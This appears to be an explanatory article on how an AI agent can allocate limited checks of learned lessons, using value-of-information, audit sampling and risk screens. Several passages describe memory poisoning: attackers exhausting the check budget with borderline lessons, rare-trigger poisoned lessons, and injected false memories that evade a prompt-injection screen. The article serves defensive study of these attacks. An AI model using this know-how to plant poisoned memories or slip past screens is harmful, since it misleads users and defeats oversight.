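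An agent that reviews its lessons once a week can see all of them before it checks any. It should rank them by the value of each check divided by the time it takes, then work down the list until the time available for checking runs out. This is optimal if all checks take the same time, and close to optimal if each takes a small part of the total. For example, a three-minute source lookup worth 0.3 hours returns six hours per hour of checking, while a half-hour replay worth 0.9 hours returns only 1.8, so the lookups should come first even though each is worth less.

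Often the agent has to decide about one lesson before it sees the next. It can set a threshold and check a lesson only if the check's value per unit of budget exceeds it. The threshold represents the value the agent could get from a unit of budget on later lessons. The coding assistant has 1,000 lessons and enough budget for 100 checks, each using the same amount, so it would start with a threshold that one lesson in ten exceeds. If it has used 70 checks after 400 lessons, it has 30 left for the other 600, so it has to raise the threshold until only one in 20 exceeds it. If it has used only 20, it can lower the threshold until about 13% do.

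*Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (Yang, 2026) compared two rules of this kind for deciding which model outputs to test. The simpler rule divides a fixed uncertainty score by the cost of the test and checks an output if the ratio is high compared with earlier ones. The other learns from results how to weight the parts of the score, and adjusts how heavily it weighs a test's cost as it uses up the budget. With the model Qwen3-8B and a budget of 20%, 54.6% of random checks found an error on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, compared with 61.0% for the simple rule and 61.9% for the learning rule. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figures were 24.6%, 38.4% and 31.0%. The learning rule therefore did not reliably do better than the simple one.

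A bigger problem was that the same score could mean different things for tests that used few resources and tests that used many. When Yang set separate thresholds for four classes of resource use, the hit rate for LLaMA3-8B on MBPP rose from 71% to 88% at a 10% budget, but the hit rate for Qwen3-8B on MATH fell from 52% to 32%. Yang suggests trying both versions on a warm-up set before choosing. The hit rate treats all errors as equally harmful, so it measures whether a rule finds bad outputs but not whether it finds the most harmful ones.

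Agents may also need a reminder of how many checks they have left. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), a search agent that saw its remaining budget at every step answered 12.8% of a set of hard web questions with a limit of ten calls per tool. Without the display, it needed a limit of 100 to reach 12.6%. The display cut costs by 31.3%. These calls were searches, but an agent that paces its own checks could plausibly benefit in the same way.

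### Reuse and shared evidence

Both g and L depend on how often the agent will use the lesson. The hour saved and the 20 hours wasted might be totals over 20 uses, each of which saves three minutes or wastes an hour. If the agent expects to use the lesson only once, a check at p = 0.05 is worth about 3 minutes instead of 57, which is less than the ten minutes a human review might take.

The gain and the loss don't always grow together. A user may notice a bad lesson after its second use and delete it, while a good one keeps saving time for years. L should therefore include only the harm from uses expected before someone finds the error, plus the harm from anything the agent builds on the lesson before then.

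One check can also settle several lessons. If two lessons come from the same web page and are either both right or both wrong, with p = 0.05, checking the first is worth 1.9 hours and checking the second after that is worth nothing. Two checks can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In the bidding example, learning both unknowns was worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 total from learning each one alone (27/96 and 1/96).

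A check shared by many facts is easy to overvalue. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, studied facts that language models had extracted from documents. Each fact links two entities, such as a person and a city, by a relation, such as "born in". A reviewer can check one whole fact, or check an entity and correct it in every fact that mentions it. A natural rule ranks entities by their chance of being wrong times the number of facts they appear in. The study compared this with a plan that gave an entity review credit only for the facts it would fully repair. With a budget of 20%, on held-out documents, the natural rule left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the errors in place.

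The simple rule fails because many facts are wrong in more than one place. In the two graphs that joined facts across documents, 28% and 29% of the errors needed more than one repair. Lin and colleagues give the example of two entity reviews, each affecting one fact. The first fact has a 60% chance of being wrong, and whenever it is wrong, both its entity and its relation are wrong. The second has a 40% chance of being wrong, and only its entity is ever wrong. Under the simple rule, the first review ranks higher, but correcting that entity would never make the fact right because the relation would still be wrong.

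The simple rule for crediting shared reviews also did worse than ignoring them, leaving 2.5 to 3.5 points more errors than reviewing facts one at a time. A better method estimated each component's chance of error separately, then multiplied to find how often a review would complete the repair. It left 1.2 to 1.8 points fewer errors than reviewing facts one at a time. A lesson drawn from a web page depends on both the page and the agent's reading of it, so a check of the page should get credit only for the lessons that the agent read correctly.

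### When lessons compete

Ranking lessons by value per unit of checking effort assumes that the agent can admit each lesson on its own merits. Sometimes it needs only one of several, for example when it has five suggested fixes for the same failing test. The checks then affect each other, because once the agent finds a good fix, it doesn't need to check the others.

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem. A searcher called Pandora faces closed boxes with unknown prizes, pays to open them one at a time, and keeps only the best prize. Each box has a reservation price, the sure prize that would make her indifferent between taking it and paying to open the box. She should open the box with the highest reservation price first, and stop when she holds a prize larger than the reservation price of every unopened box. If a box holds a prize R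 with probability q and is otherwise empty, and opening it costs c, its reservation price is R − c/q.

This can put a box with a lower average payoff first. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop one technology that would save 100 or 55 with equal probability, or another that would save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The first is cheaper and faster to develop and has higher expected savings, but the best plan starts with the second, because a result of 240 would end the search and after a failure the firm could still turn to the first.

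Weitzman noted that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions, including that no new boxes arrive during the search and that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. The rule also requires Pandora to open a box before she can take its prize, whereas an agent can admit a lesson unchecked. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, removed that requirement. With one box, the solution has the same form as the rule for a single lesson, and opening the box is again worth most when taking it unopened and leaving it are equally good. No fixed ranking is always best when there are several boxes.

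In one of Doval's examples, a student has offers from two schools. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5, and school B is worth 0 or 3. If the student had to visit a school before accepting, it would be best to visit A first, but if the student can accept without a visit, it is best to visit B first, because if B turns out to be worth 0, the student can take A without visiting it. Similarly, an agent with two rival fixes may do best to check the one it would not accept without checking.

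### Labels that teach and checks that protect

Active learning is the study of which examples people should label for a machine learning model. Its best-known rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example whose predicted class is least certain. Of the three lessons above, it would pick the one with p = 0.5, where a check is worth 0.5 hours, over the one with p = 0.05, where a check is worth 0.95 hours. An agent that used 100 checks on lessons like the first would gain 50 hours, instead of the 95 it would gain on lessons like the second. The rule would be right if a bad lesson wasted as much time as a good one saved, because the value of a check would then peak at p = 0.5.

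In *Selective Supervision*, Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007) chose which examples to label by expected savings instead of uncertainty. Their method estimates how much a label would reduce the total cost of the model's future mistakes, given how often people will use the model, and subtracts the cost of the label. It selects the example with the highest result and can stop when no result is positive. When one type of error costs ten times as much as the other, the best example to label moves towards the class with the more expensive errors.

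They tested this on 207 voicemail messages one person had received, charging one cent per second of listening and ten dollars per misclassified message. After they used the method to choose 20 messages to label, the total cost of identifying callers close to the recipient was $518, compared with $635 when they chose the messages at random. The cost of identifying calls from mobile phones fell from $728 to $632. For urgent messages the difference was too small to be meaningful, perhaps because the model could barely tell them apart from the rest. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost (2007), in *Decision-Centric Active Learning of Binary-Outcome Models*, likewise choose labels to improve decisions rather than the model's accuracy.

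Checking the most uncertain lesson can still make sense if the result is evidence about many others. The coding assistant might find a new site with 40 candidate lessons and think it equally likely that all are good or all are bad. One check would then settle all 40 and be worth 20 hours, far more than any check in the table. Most sources mix good and bad lessons, so one check would reveal less, but the first few checks of an unfamiliar source are often worth more than their effect on the checked lessons alone. *Breaking Boundaries* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2009) uses one calculation to account for both the case at hand and the improvement of the model.

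### Holding a lesson until use reveals more

An agent that waits may get the evidence a check would provide without having to check. SIPTA's lecture notes from a summer school on probability, *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022), state a theorem that supports waiting. If a person can delay a decision to see free evidence that might change it, delaying is strictly better.

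But holding a lesson usually means losing some of its benefit. If later events will show whether the lesson is right, and the agent loses a share d of the lesson's uses while it waits, holding is worth (1 − d)(1 − p)g. Holding is better than a perfect check when d(1 − p)g is less than c, and better than admitting the lesson at once when d(1 − p)g is less than pL. With p = 0.05 and a tenth of the uses lost, the delay loses about six minutes, so holding is better than a 15-minute check. With p = 0.001, the same delay loses more than the 0.02 hours the agent would expect to lose by admitting the lesson immediately, so it should admit it.

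An agent can test some lessons without relying on them. It can check "the test server fails every Friday" by seeing what happens next Friday. But it can't learn whether a repair script works without running it, and a poisoned lesson written for a rare situation will look harmless until that situation arises.

By waiting, the agent also learns which lessons it needs. If 98% of the coding assistant's 1,000 lessons were never reused, as on the EvoMap network, it could store them all unchecked and check each one when a task first called for it, which would take about 20 checks. The unused share is probably lower for notes that an agent writes about its own work, and the task has to wait for the check. But when the agent checks a lesson at first use, it can take account of what it is about to do. Nakayashiki's models had to choose their checks before that information was available.

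### When p and L are guesses

The main objection to this approach is that an agent doesn't know p or L. The effect of a bad guess depends on what the agent would do without a check. If it would reject the lesson, the value of the check is (1 − p)g, which doesn't depend on L and changes little between p = 0.5 and p = 0.6. If it would admit the lesson, the value is pL, so underestimating either number tenfold makes the check look a tenth as useful as it is. Bad guesses therefore matter most for lessons the agent trusts enough to admit unchecked, and it seldom discovers them because it seldom checks those lessons.

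Studies of related problems suggest that the estimates matter more than the method that uses them. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) divides a budget among language models of different quality. In one calculation, the information missing from the quality estimates was worth about $35,000, and the paper concludes that better information offers more than a more elaborate optimizer. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), on dividing computing effort among problems, recommends putting the next unit of effort where it adds most if past results provide a calibrated signal. For an agent's lessons, calibrated would mean that about 5% of the lessons it rates as 5% likely to be bad really are bad. Without such a signal, according to the paper, no rule is likely to do much better than equal shares.

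Better estimates don't always help either. In the study by Lin and colleagues, more than half of the extracted facts were wrong, and with a budget of 10% the existing scores already filled about 99% of the review slots with real errors. An extra verification pass by another model could hardly improve on that. At a 30% budget, the pass added 33 repairs for one set of facts and 71 for another. When the researchers removed wrong facts until only a fifth were wrong, the gain from the pass at the 10% budget rose from −1 to 22 repairs on the first set and from 9 to 56 on the second. Most streams of lessons probably resemble this cleaner case, where bad items are harder to find.

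The estimates themselves cost money. People can label a sample of lessons directly, or a model can judge many lessons while people label enough of them to correct for its errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the price of a human label above which the second method is cheaper. If the model's judgments are too unreliable, direct labelling is better at any price.

An attacker makes the problem worse, because the attacker writes the text from which the agent estimates p. The agent will admit a poisoned lesson unchecked if it looks like the ones with p = 0.001. The attacker can also use up the week's checks by submitting 100 harmless lessons that look borderline, then send the poisoned one. *Online Knapsack Problem under Expected Capacity Constraint* (2017) shows that if an adversary chooses the value and cost of every item, no rule that spends a fixed budget on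 items as they arrive can guarantee more than 1/n of what a planner who saw all n items in advance would achieve. That adversary controls the whole stream, which is far more power than someone who publishes a few web pages has.

A cautious agent can use the highest plausible p instead of its best guess. If its best guess for a lesson is p = 0.001 but p could plausibly be 0.02, a check is worth up to 0.4 hours instead of 0.02 hours. The agent can also estimate L from what a lesson would allow it to do, such as delete files, since an attacker can change the wording of a lesson more easily than the agent's permissions. But if the coding assistant makes a pessimistic estimate for every lesson from the web, it has 300 urgent candidates for 100 checks and still needs a way to choose among them.

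Another defence is to choose some of the checks without using the estimates. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, mix random sampling with sampling where a model is most uncertain, and base the mix on how reliable the uncertainty scores are. The resulting estimate is never worse than one from random sampling alone. This guarantee applies to estimates, such as the share of lessons that are bad, but not to the number of bad lessons an agent catches.

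For the coding assistant, this might mean choosing 80 lessons by value and 20 at random from the other 920. If each of the 20 checks it gives up is worth 0.3 hours and each random check is worth 0.02, the change loses 5.6 hours a week. A poisoned lesson among the 920 would still have a 98% chance of going unchecked. But in 50 weeks the assistant would make 1,000 random checks of lessons it would otherwise have skipped. If it had rated them all at p = 0.001, it should find about one bad lesson, and finding 20 would show that its estimates were far too low.

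## What does a random sample of lessons reveal, and what does it miss?

The 20 random checks in that plan are a small audit. Auditors rarely examine every transaction, and the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, covers how they can judge an account by testing part of it. In one of its examples, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a list of 1,000, finds overstatements totaling $3,000 in those 50 items, and projects a $60,000 overstatement for the whole list.

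This works only if every item has a chance of selection, as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) requires. An agent that samples only the lessons it is about to admit learns nothing about the good lessons it rejects. It has to sample rejected lessons too if it wants to measure both how often it admits bad lessons and how often it rejects good ones.

### The chance of finding a bad lesson

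If a share q of the lessons is bad and the agent checks n of them at random, the chance that all n are good is about (1 − q)^n. The chance of finding at least one bad lesson is therefore about

1 − (1 − q)^n.

To rule out a bad share of q with 95% confidence, the agent needs roughly 3/q random checks that all come back clean. If the share were q, the probability of n clean checks would be (1 − q)^n, which falls below 0.05 when n is about 3/q.

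| Bad share | Chance that 100 checks find at least one bad lesson | Clean checks needed to rule out this share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

One of the PCAOB's examples matches the second row. If an auditor can tolerate an error rate of 5% and finds no errors in 60 items, the auditor may accept the result. Two errors may be too many, even though two in 60 is only 3.3%. A population with a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer errors in a sample of 60 about 42% of the time, so finding two is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

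The total number of lessons hardly affects how many an agent needs to sample, unless the total is small. An agent that meets 100,000 lessons needs about the same 299 checks as one that meets 10,000, but it needs about ten times as much work to find and remove all the bad lessons.

If ten of the coding assistant's 1,000 weekly lessons are bad, 100 random checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one. (This is slightly higher than the 63% in the table because the assistant draws from a small pool and never checks the same lesson twice.) But on average the checks find only one of the ten and miss the other nine. So a random sample is much better for estimating how many lessons are bad than for removing the bad ones.

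Even if all 100 checks come back clean, almost 3% of the lessons, or 28, could still be bad. The usual formula for a margin of error misses this because it uses the variation within the sample, and a sample with no errors has none. The margin comes out as zero, which wrongly implies that the error rate is certain to be zero. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a review of auditing methods, describes this as a common problem. Across 55 sets of customer debts, the median error rate was 2.4%, so a sample of 100 items would typically contain only about two errors.

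All of this assumes that the checks are right, and a larger sample doesn't help if they aren't. If 1% of lessons were bad, about 18% would fail EDV's unanimous vote, and nearly all of those would be good. The agent can correct for this using the vote's error rates, m for bad lessons that pass (12%) and f for good lessons that fail (17.5%). If r is the share of all lessons that fail, the bad share is

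(r − f)/(1 − m − f).

But an error of one percentage point in f changes the answer by about 1.4 points, which is more than the 1% the agent is trying to measure. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using a model as judge could reduce the number of human labels on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, in only 6 of 56 model-judge pairings, even under favourable assumptions. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, it never did. A few reliable checks usually measure a rare problem better than many unreliable ones.

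### What to do when a sample fails

A random sample protects the agent mainly by prompting it to follow up on bad results. IAASA requires auditors to investigate the cause of every error they find. If many errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may decide to test every item with that feature.

Suppose all ten bad lessons come from one website, which supplied 20 of the week's 1,000 lessons. The assistant samples 80 lessons at random and keeps 20 checks in reserve. It has a 57% chance of finding a bad one, and if it does, it can use the reserve to check everything else from that site. On average it catches 5.7 bad lessons, compared with one if it uses all 100 checks on the random sample and only deletes what it finds. But if the bad lessons came from ten unrelated places, the follow-up would find nothing more.

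When an agent deletes a bad lesson, it should also raise p, the estimated chance that a lesson is bad, for similar lessons. Auditors work under similar rules. IAASA's standard lets them treat an error as a one-off only in extremely rare circumstances, after further tests have shown with a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't affect the rest. The PCAOB also expects auditors who find more errors than they had planned for to revise their risk assessments and reconsider other tests that relied on them.

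Rejecting the whole batch is usually an overreaction. If each good lesson saves one hour and each bad one loses 20, as before, a batch of 1,000 lessons with ten bad ones is still worth 790 hours. Rejecting a batch unchecked makes sense only if more than 4.8% of its lessons are bad, since gains and losses cancel at that share. If the assistant checks 62 lessons and finds none bad, it can rule out a share that high with 95% confidence. Finding five or more bad lessons in 100 checks would be a good reason to hold the batch and investigate.

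Holding works only if the lessons are not yet in use. The assistant could keep each day's lessons out of memory until it has finished checking the day's sample, which delays them slightly. If it admits them first, it needs a way to roll them back, and it has to decide how far back to go. A website that supplies 20 lessons a week gets about two checks a week at a 10% checking rate. Two clean checks are consistent with a bad share as high as 78%, so last week's clean result is no reason to keep last week's lessons. Ruling out even a 10% bad share takes 29 clean checks, or about 15 weeks. One bad lesson from a small source may therefore call into question months of earlier lessons and any later ones built on them.

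### Dividing the sample between groups

An agent can often get a more precise estimate by dividing the lessons into groups, or strata, and sampling each group separately. Proportional allocation uses the same checking rate in every group. The allocation that gives the most precise estimate of the total is

n_k = n × N_kσ_k / (N_1σ_1 + N_2σ_2 + …),

where n is the total number of checks, n_k the number that go to group k, N_k the number of lessons in that group and σ_k the standard deviation within it. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman's paper of 1934, although *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem* (2022) also credits Tschuprow, who published in 1923. When each lesson is simply good or bad, σ is √(q(1 − q)). A group gets more checks if it is large or if its lessons are hard to predict.

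In the example from the first section, one in ten of the assistant's 300 web lessons is bad, and so is one in a hundred of its 700 other lessons, for a total of 37 bad lessons. This makes σ 0.30 for the web lessons and about 0.10 for the others, so Nσ is 90 for the web lessons and about 70 for the others. Neyman allocation gives the web lessons 56 checks and the others 44.

| How the assistant divides 100 checks | Web lessons checked | Other lessons checked | Bad lessons caught, on average | Typical error in the estimated total of 37 |
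|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on web lessons | 100 | 0 | 10 | no estimate possible |
| Neyman allocation | 56 | 44 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| Equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 5.5 | 15.0 |
| Proportional | 30 | 70 | 3.7 | 17.5 |

Neyman allocation is as precise here as a proportional sample of about 133 checks, and it also catches more bad lessons. But equal allocation does almost as well. Even the best estimate is rough after one week.

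Checking the same number of items from each group can be much less accurate than proportional allocation when the groups differ greatly in size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. Most answers fell into a few large groups, so equal allocation put too many labels in the small ones. Neyman allocation barely improved on proportional allocation, even though it used the true spread within each group.

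A real agent has to estimate that spread from the same checks it is trying to allocate. *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats this as a series of decisions, using each result to help decide where the next check should go. Simply putting the observed spread into the formula is risky. If the first five lessons checked from a group are all good, the observed spread is zero, and the formula gives that group no more checks. An agent that uses this method should keep a minimum number of checks for every group. The formula can also assign a group more checks than it has lessons. In that case, *Probability Sampling Designs* (2016) recommends checking the whole group and dividing the remaining checks among the others.

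### Sampling by size

So far every lesson in a group has been equally likely to be checked, whether the agent will use it once or 200 times. Auditors had a similar problem with invoices of very different sizes. Around 1960, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells worked with Frederick Stephan of Princeton on a method, now called monetary-unit sampling, that samples dollars instead of invoices.

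The auditor lists the items, adds up their values and picks dollars at regular intervals along the running total. The auditor then checks each item that contains one of those dollars. A $10,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be checked as a $1,000 one, and any item larger than the interval is certain to be checked. In a worked example from the European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2017), auditors plan 45 checks among 2,344 publicly funded projects. Eleven projects are larger than the interval and account for 49% of the money. The auditors examine all eleven, then draw the other 34 from the remaining projects with probability proportional to size.

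For lessons, expected uses can take the place of dollars. Suppose the assistant expects to use ten of its 1,000 lessons 200 times each, 90 of them ten times each, and the other 900 twice each. That makes 4,700 expected uses, so 100 checks allow one for every 47 uses. Each of the ten most-used lessons exceeds this interval in expected uses, so the assistant checks them all. It has 90 checks left for the remaining 2,700 uses, which gives a new interval of 30. A lesson with ten expected uses then has a one-in-three chance of being checked, and a lesson with two has a one-in-15 chance, so the assistant checks about 30 of the former and 60 of the latter. The lessons it checks account for about 51% of all expected uses, compared with 10% under a simple random sample.

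To estimate the total error, auditors calculate each item's taint, which is its error divided by its recorded value. For a lesson, taint is the share of its uses that go wrong. If one of the ten most-used lessons always fails, it accounts for 200 bad uses. Each of the other 90 checks represents 30 uses. If those checks find one lesson that always fails and one that fails half the time, the taints add up to 1.5, which gives 1.5 × 30 = 45 more bad uses. The estimated total is 245 bad uses out of 4,700, or about 5%.

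The method assumes that an error can't be larger than the item's recorded value. This is reasonable for an invoice that a customer may not pay, but a lesson that should save an hour can waste 20. The agent should measure a lesson's size by the most harm it could do (expected uses times the worst harm per use), not by its expected benefit. Otherwise, a rarely used script that can delete a customer's data may have almost no chance of being checked. Items with a recorded value of zero have no chance of being selected, and *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* advises auditors to examine them separately. Lessons that the agent expects never to use also have a size of zero, so it should check them separately too.

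### Correcting for unequal checking rates

A raw count of bad lessons is misleading when some lessons are more likely to be checked than others. If the assistant checks 50% of the lessons from unfamiliar sources and 2% of those from trusted sources, it might find five bad lessons in the first group and one in the second. The raw count would then make it seem that unfamiliar sources supply five-sixths of the bad lessons.

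To correct this, the assistant weights each bad lesson it finds by one over the checking rate for that source. Each one from an unfamiliar source counts as 1/0.5 = 2, and the one from a trusted source counts as 1/0.02 = 50. The estimates are then about 10 and 50 bad lessons, so trusted sources supply five-sixths of the total. If the week had 1,000 lessons and 100 checks, these rates would imply about 167 lessons from unfamiliar sources and 833 from trusted ones, and 6% of each group would be bad. An agent that set its checking rates from the raw counts would keep checking trusted sources less often, even though their lessons are just as likely to be bad.

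The correction removes the bias, but the estimate is still imprecise. The estimate of 50 bad lessons comes from finding one in about 17 checks, and the 95% range runs from one to about 240. A very low checking rate saves effort, but each finding then counts for so much that one lucky or unlucky draw can dominate the total.

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines this weighting with sampling by size. After each check, the method updates a range for the share of the money that is misstated, and the auditor stops once the range is narrow enough. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, the range stays valid even though the auditor looks at it after every check. An agent could use this method to stop sampling early in a week with few errors and use its remaining checks on the most valuable lessons.

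The weighting also lets an agent use a model's guesses about the lessons it doesn't check. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) starts with a model's prediction for every item, then corrects the total for the errors found by checking, each divided by the probability of checking that item. Suppose a model labels 20 of 1,000 lessons as bad. The agent checks all 20 and finds that four are good, then checks a random 80 of the other 980 and finds one that is bad. The estimate is 20 − 4 + 980/80, or about 28 bad lessons. This estimate is right on average however poor the model is, but a poor model makes it noisier.

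The estimate is most precise when the probability of checking an item is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on it. In some of Zrnic and Candès's experiments, this approach needed over 80% fewer labels than a method that used no model. It is risky when the model is confident and wrong. If the agent checks a lesson with probability 0.01 because the model rates it as almost certainly good, and the lesson is bad, that one finding adds 100 to the estimated number of bad lessons. Li and colleagues showed this risk on survey data about a presidential candidate's approval rating. When they trained the model on too little data for its uncertainty estimates to be reliable, choosing people by uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing at random.

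Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn from data how much the checking rate should rise with the model's uncertainty, instead of assuming that the two are proportional. They used chest X-rays to compare how common enlarged hearts are in people above and below 40. Their estimate was about as precise as one from a random sample with nearly three times as many expert labels. For an agent, the method could reduce the number of checks needed to estimate how common bad lessons are, but not the number needed to catch them.

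### When lessons are linked

Lessons often come in groups that are good or bad together, because one author wrote them all or the agent derived them from the same mistake. In the running example, the assistant draws individual lessons at random from a list it already has, so its chance of finding at least one of the ten bad lessons is 65% whether they come from one website or ten.

Checking lessons in groups can make bad ones much harder to find. If 50 websites supply 20 lessons each, 100 checks spread at random across all 1,000 lessons have a 65% chance of finding at least one of ten bad lessons. If the assistant saves effort by checking every lesson from five randomly chosen sites instead, it still makes 100 checks, but its chance falls to 10% when all ten bad lessons come from one site. IAASA warns auditors against sampling blocks of neighbouring items because neighbours tend to be alike.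 It is better to spread the first checks across many sources and concentrate on one only after finding something wrong there.

Linked lessons also make future lessons harder to predict. Zrnic and Candès assume that each item is an independent draw from the same distribution, and an agent makes a similar assumption when it uses this month's sample to decide how much to check next month. If 299 clean lessons all came from three websites, and each site is either entirely good or entirely bad, the agent has only three independent observations. It can then be 95% confident only that no more than 63% of such sites are bad. The assumption also fails when a library changes, the agent starts a different kind of work, or an attacker chooses what to send next.

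## Can cheap screens and source labels decide which lessons get a full check?

In a purely random sample, a note from an unknown website is as likely to get a full check as one from the user. An agent can catch more bad lessons with a two-stage scheme. It first runs a screen that uses little compute on every lesson, such as a keyword filter, a quick question to a small model or a lookup of the lesson's source. It then uses the results to sort the lessons into risk tiers and checks each tier at a different rate. The coding assistant might check every lesson in the high-risk tier and one in 20 in the low-risk tier.

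Some memory defences already compute a score that could serve as the screen. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds up eight signals using fixed rules, without calling a model. A lesson's source and the steps it has passed through carry 44% of the weight, and most of the rest comes from its wording. The system uses the score and some further conditions to decide whether to store the lesson, store it with a warning, quarantine it or reject it. *MemSentry* (2026) combines trust in the source with an estimate of how much of a system the memory could affect, so its score reflects both p, the probability that a lesson is bad, and L, the loss from a bad lesson.

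### How many bad lessons land in the low tier

Suppose a screen misses a share m of the bad lessons and flags a share f of the good ones. Out of N lessons, the low tier then receives

N × p × m

bad lessons, and the high tier receives

N × (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

lessons in total. Take a week in which ten of the assistant's 1,000 lessons are bad and the screen flags 5% of the good ones. The assistant checks everything in the high tier and uses the rest of its 100 checks at random in the low tier.

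| Share of bad lessons the screen misses | Lessons in the high tier | Bad lessons in the low tier | Bad lessons caught, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | 57.5 | 2 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 54.5 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 95% | 50 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 49.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

A screen that misses a fifth of the bad lessons raises the average number caught from one, with purely random checks, to eight. A screen that misses 95% of them flags good and bad lessons equally often, so it is no better than chance. A screen that misses all of them is worse than no screen, because half the checks then go to harmless lessons.

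Even at a miss rate of 20%, only 8 of the 57.5 flagged lessons are bad. If the screen flagged 15% of good lessons instead of 5%, the high tier would hold 156.5 lessons, the budget would cover 64% of them, and the assistant would catch 5.1 bad lessons instead of 8.1. GovMem flagged too many lessons by an even larger share, sending 69% of candidates to a person.

An agent could also reject every lesson in the high tier and save its checks. If a good lesson saves one hour and a bad one wastes 20, as before, that would avoid 160 hours of waste but give up 49.5 hours of savings. Checking the high tier recovers those 49.5 hours, so each check there is worth about 0.86 hours, almost entirely because it usually keeps a good lesson that would otherwise be rejected. A check in the low tier, where about 0.2% of lessons are bad, is worth about two and a half minutes.

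All of this depends on the miss rate, and a screen can have very different miss rates for different kinds of bad lesson.

### False statements that look like true ones

Karunanidhi tested a screen that was good at finding hidden instructions but useless against plain falsehoods. The test used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short pieces of conversation stating a wrong answer. These 360 false memories made up 1.2% of the memory and cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory ranked first in the search results for every question, and one in five of the memories that reached the answering model was false.

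The screen had four stages: a check of the text's format, a search for secrets such as passwords, rules for spotting instructions aimed at the model, and a language model used as a classifier. It caught 83.2% of a set of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. It flagged 0.1% of ordinary text and 3.5% of harmless text that contained suspicious-looking words. (The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, but the 1.5% comes from a version without the classifier, and that version caught only 62%.) The same screen refused none of the 360 false memories. By the rule for clean samples in the previous section, this rules out a detection rate above about 0.8% for statements of this kind.

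In one case the user had 20 music playlists, but the false memory put the number at 15. Both versions are ordinary sentences, and nobody could tell which was true without checking the user's account or other records. Karunanidhi argues that a better classifier wouldn't help, because a screen would already need to have the right answer to recognize the false one. This seems right for any screen that reads each lesson alone. A screen that also compared new lessons with stored ones might have detected the conflict between 15 and 20, which would be enough to put the lesson in the high tier, though not to show which number was correct. But it would also flag every real change, such as a user deleting five playlists, and it would miss a false statement that was the first on its subject.

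Even the 83.2% may not hold for other attacks. Without the classifier, the screen caught 155 injections, all because its search for secrets found text that looked like login details. The rules written to catch injected instructions found none of them, so a developer who knew only the overall detection rate could easily expect too much from those rules.

If the coding assistant used this screen and its ten bad lessons resembled those injections, the screen would put about eight of them in the high tier, along with perhaps one good lesson. If the bad lessons were plain false statements, it would put all ten in the low tier. The assistant could still catch about one of them by using its checks on random lessons from that tier, but it would catch none if it admitted every lesson that passed the screen.

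Other screens flag too much harmless text. Two detectors in Karunanidhi's comparison flagged 42.8% of the harmless text that contained suspicious-looking words. An assistant that works on security software would have many harmless notes with such words, and false alarms could use up its checks.

### Trusting the source instead of the text

An agent can record where a lesson came from without judging whether it is true. When Karunanidhi's system, Aegis, searched its memory, it ranked each memory by a weighted sum of its similarity to the question and the trust level of its source. The trust level was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted channels such as web pages.

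The system shipped with a weight of 0.60 on similarity and 0.15 on trust. This gave a trusted memory an advantage of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, which an untrusted one could cancel by being 0.105/0.60 = 0.175 more similar to the question. The false memories reused the questions' wording and were 0.32 more similar to them than the genuine evidence was. Accuracy was 0.317 with the trust weight and 0.300 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80).

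Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, which raised accuracy to 0.475. In a second test, about a fifth of the stored memories were harmless but carried the untrusted label, and the new weights raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. Part of that gain came from removing unhelpful memories, since none of the harmless untrusted ones held an answer.

A third test had no false memories, but the memories that held the answers came through an untrusted channel. Adding the trust weight cut accuracy from 0.858 to 0.0417, and the search returned no memory with the needed evidence for any of the 120 questions. The penalty for an untrusted source was now 0.245, more than half of the 0.45 given for a perfect match, so any moderately relevant trusted memory outranked an untrusted one. The system usually declined to answer rather than make something up.

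Karunanidhi designed this as a worst case and expects the loss to be proportional in practice, so a system that gets a tenth of its evidence from untrusted sources would lose about a tenth of its answerable questions. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but doesn't test this.

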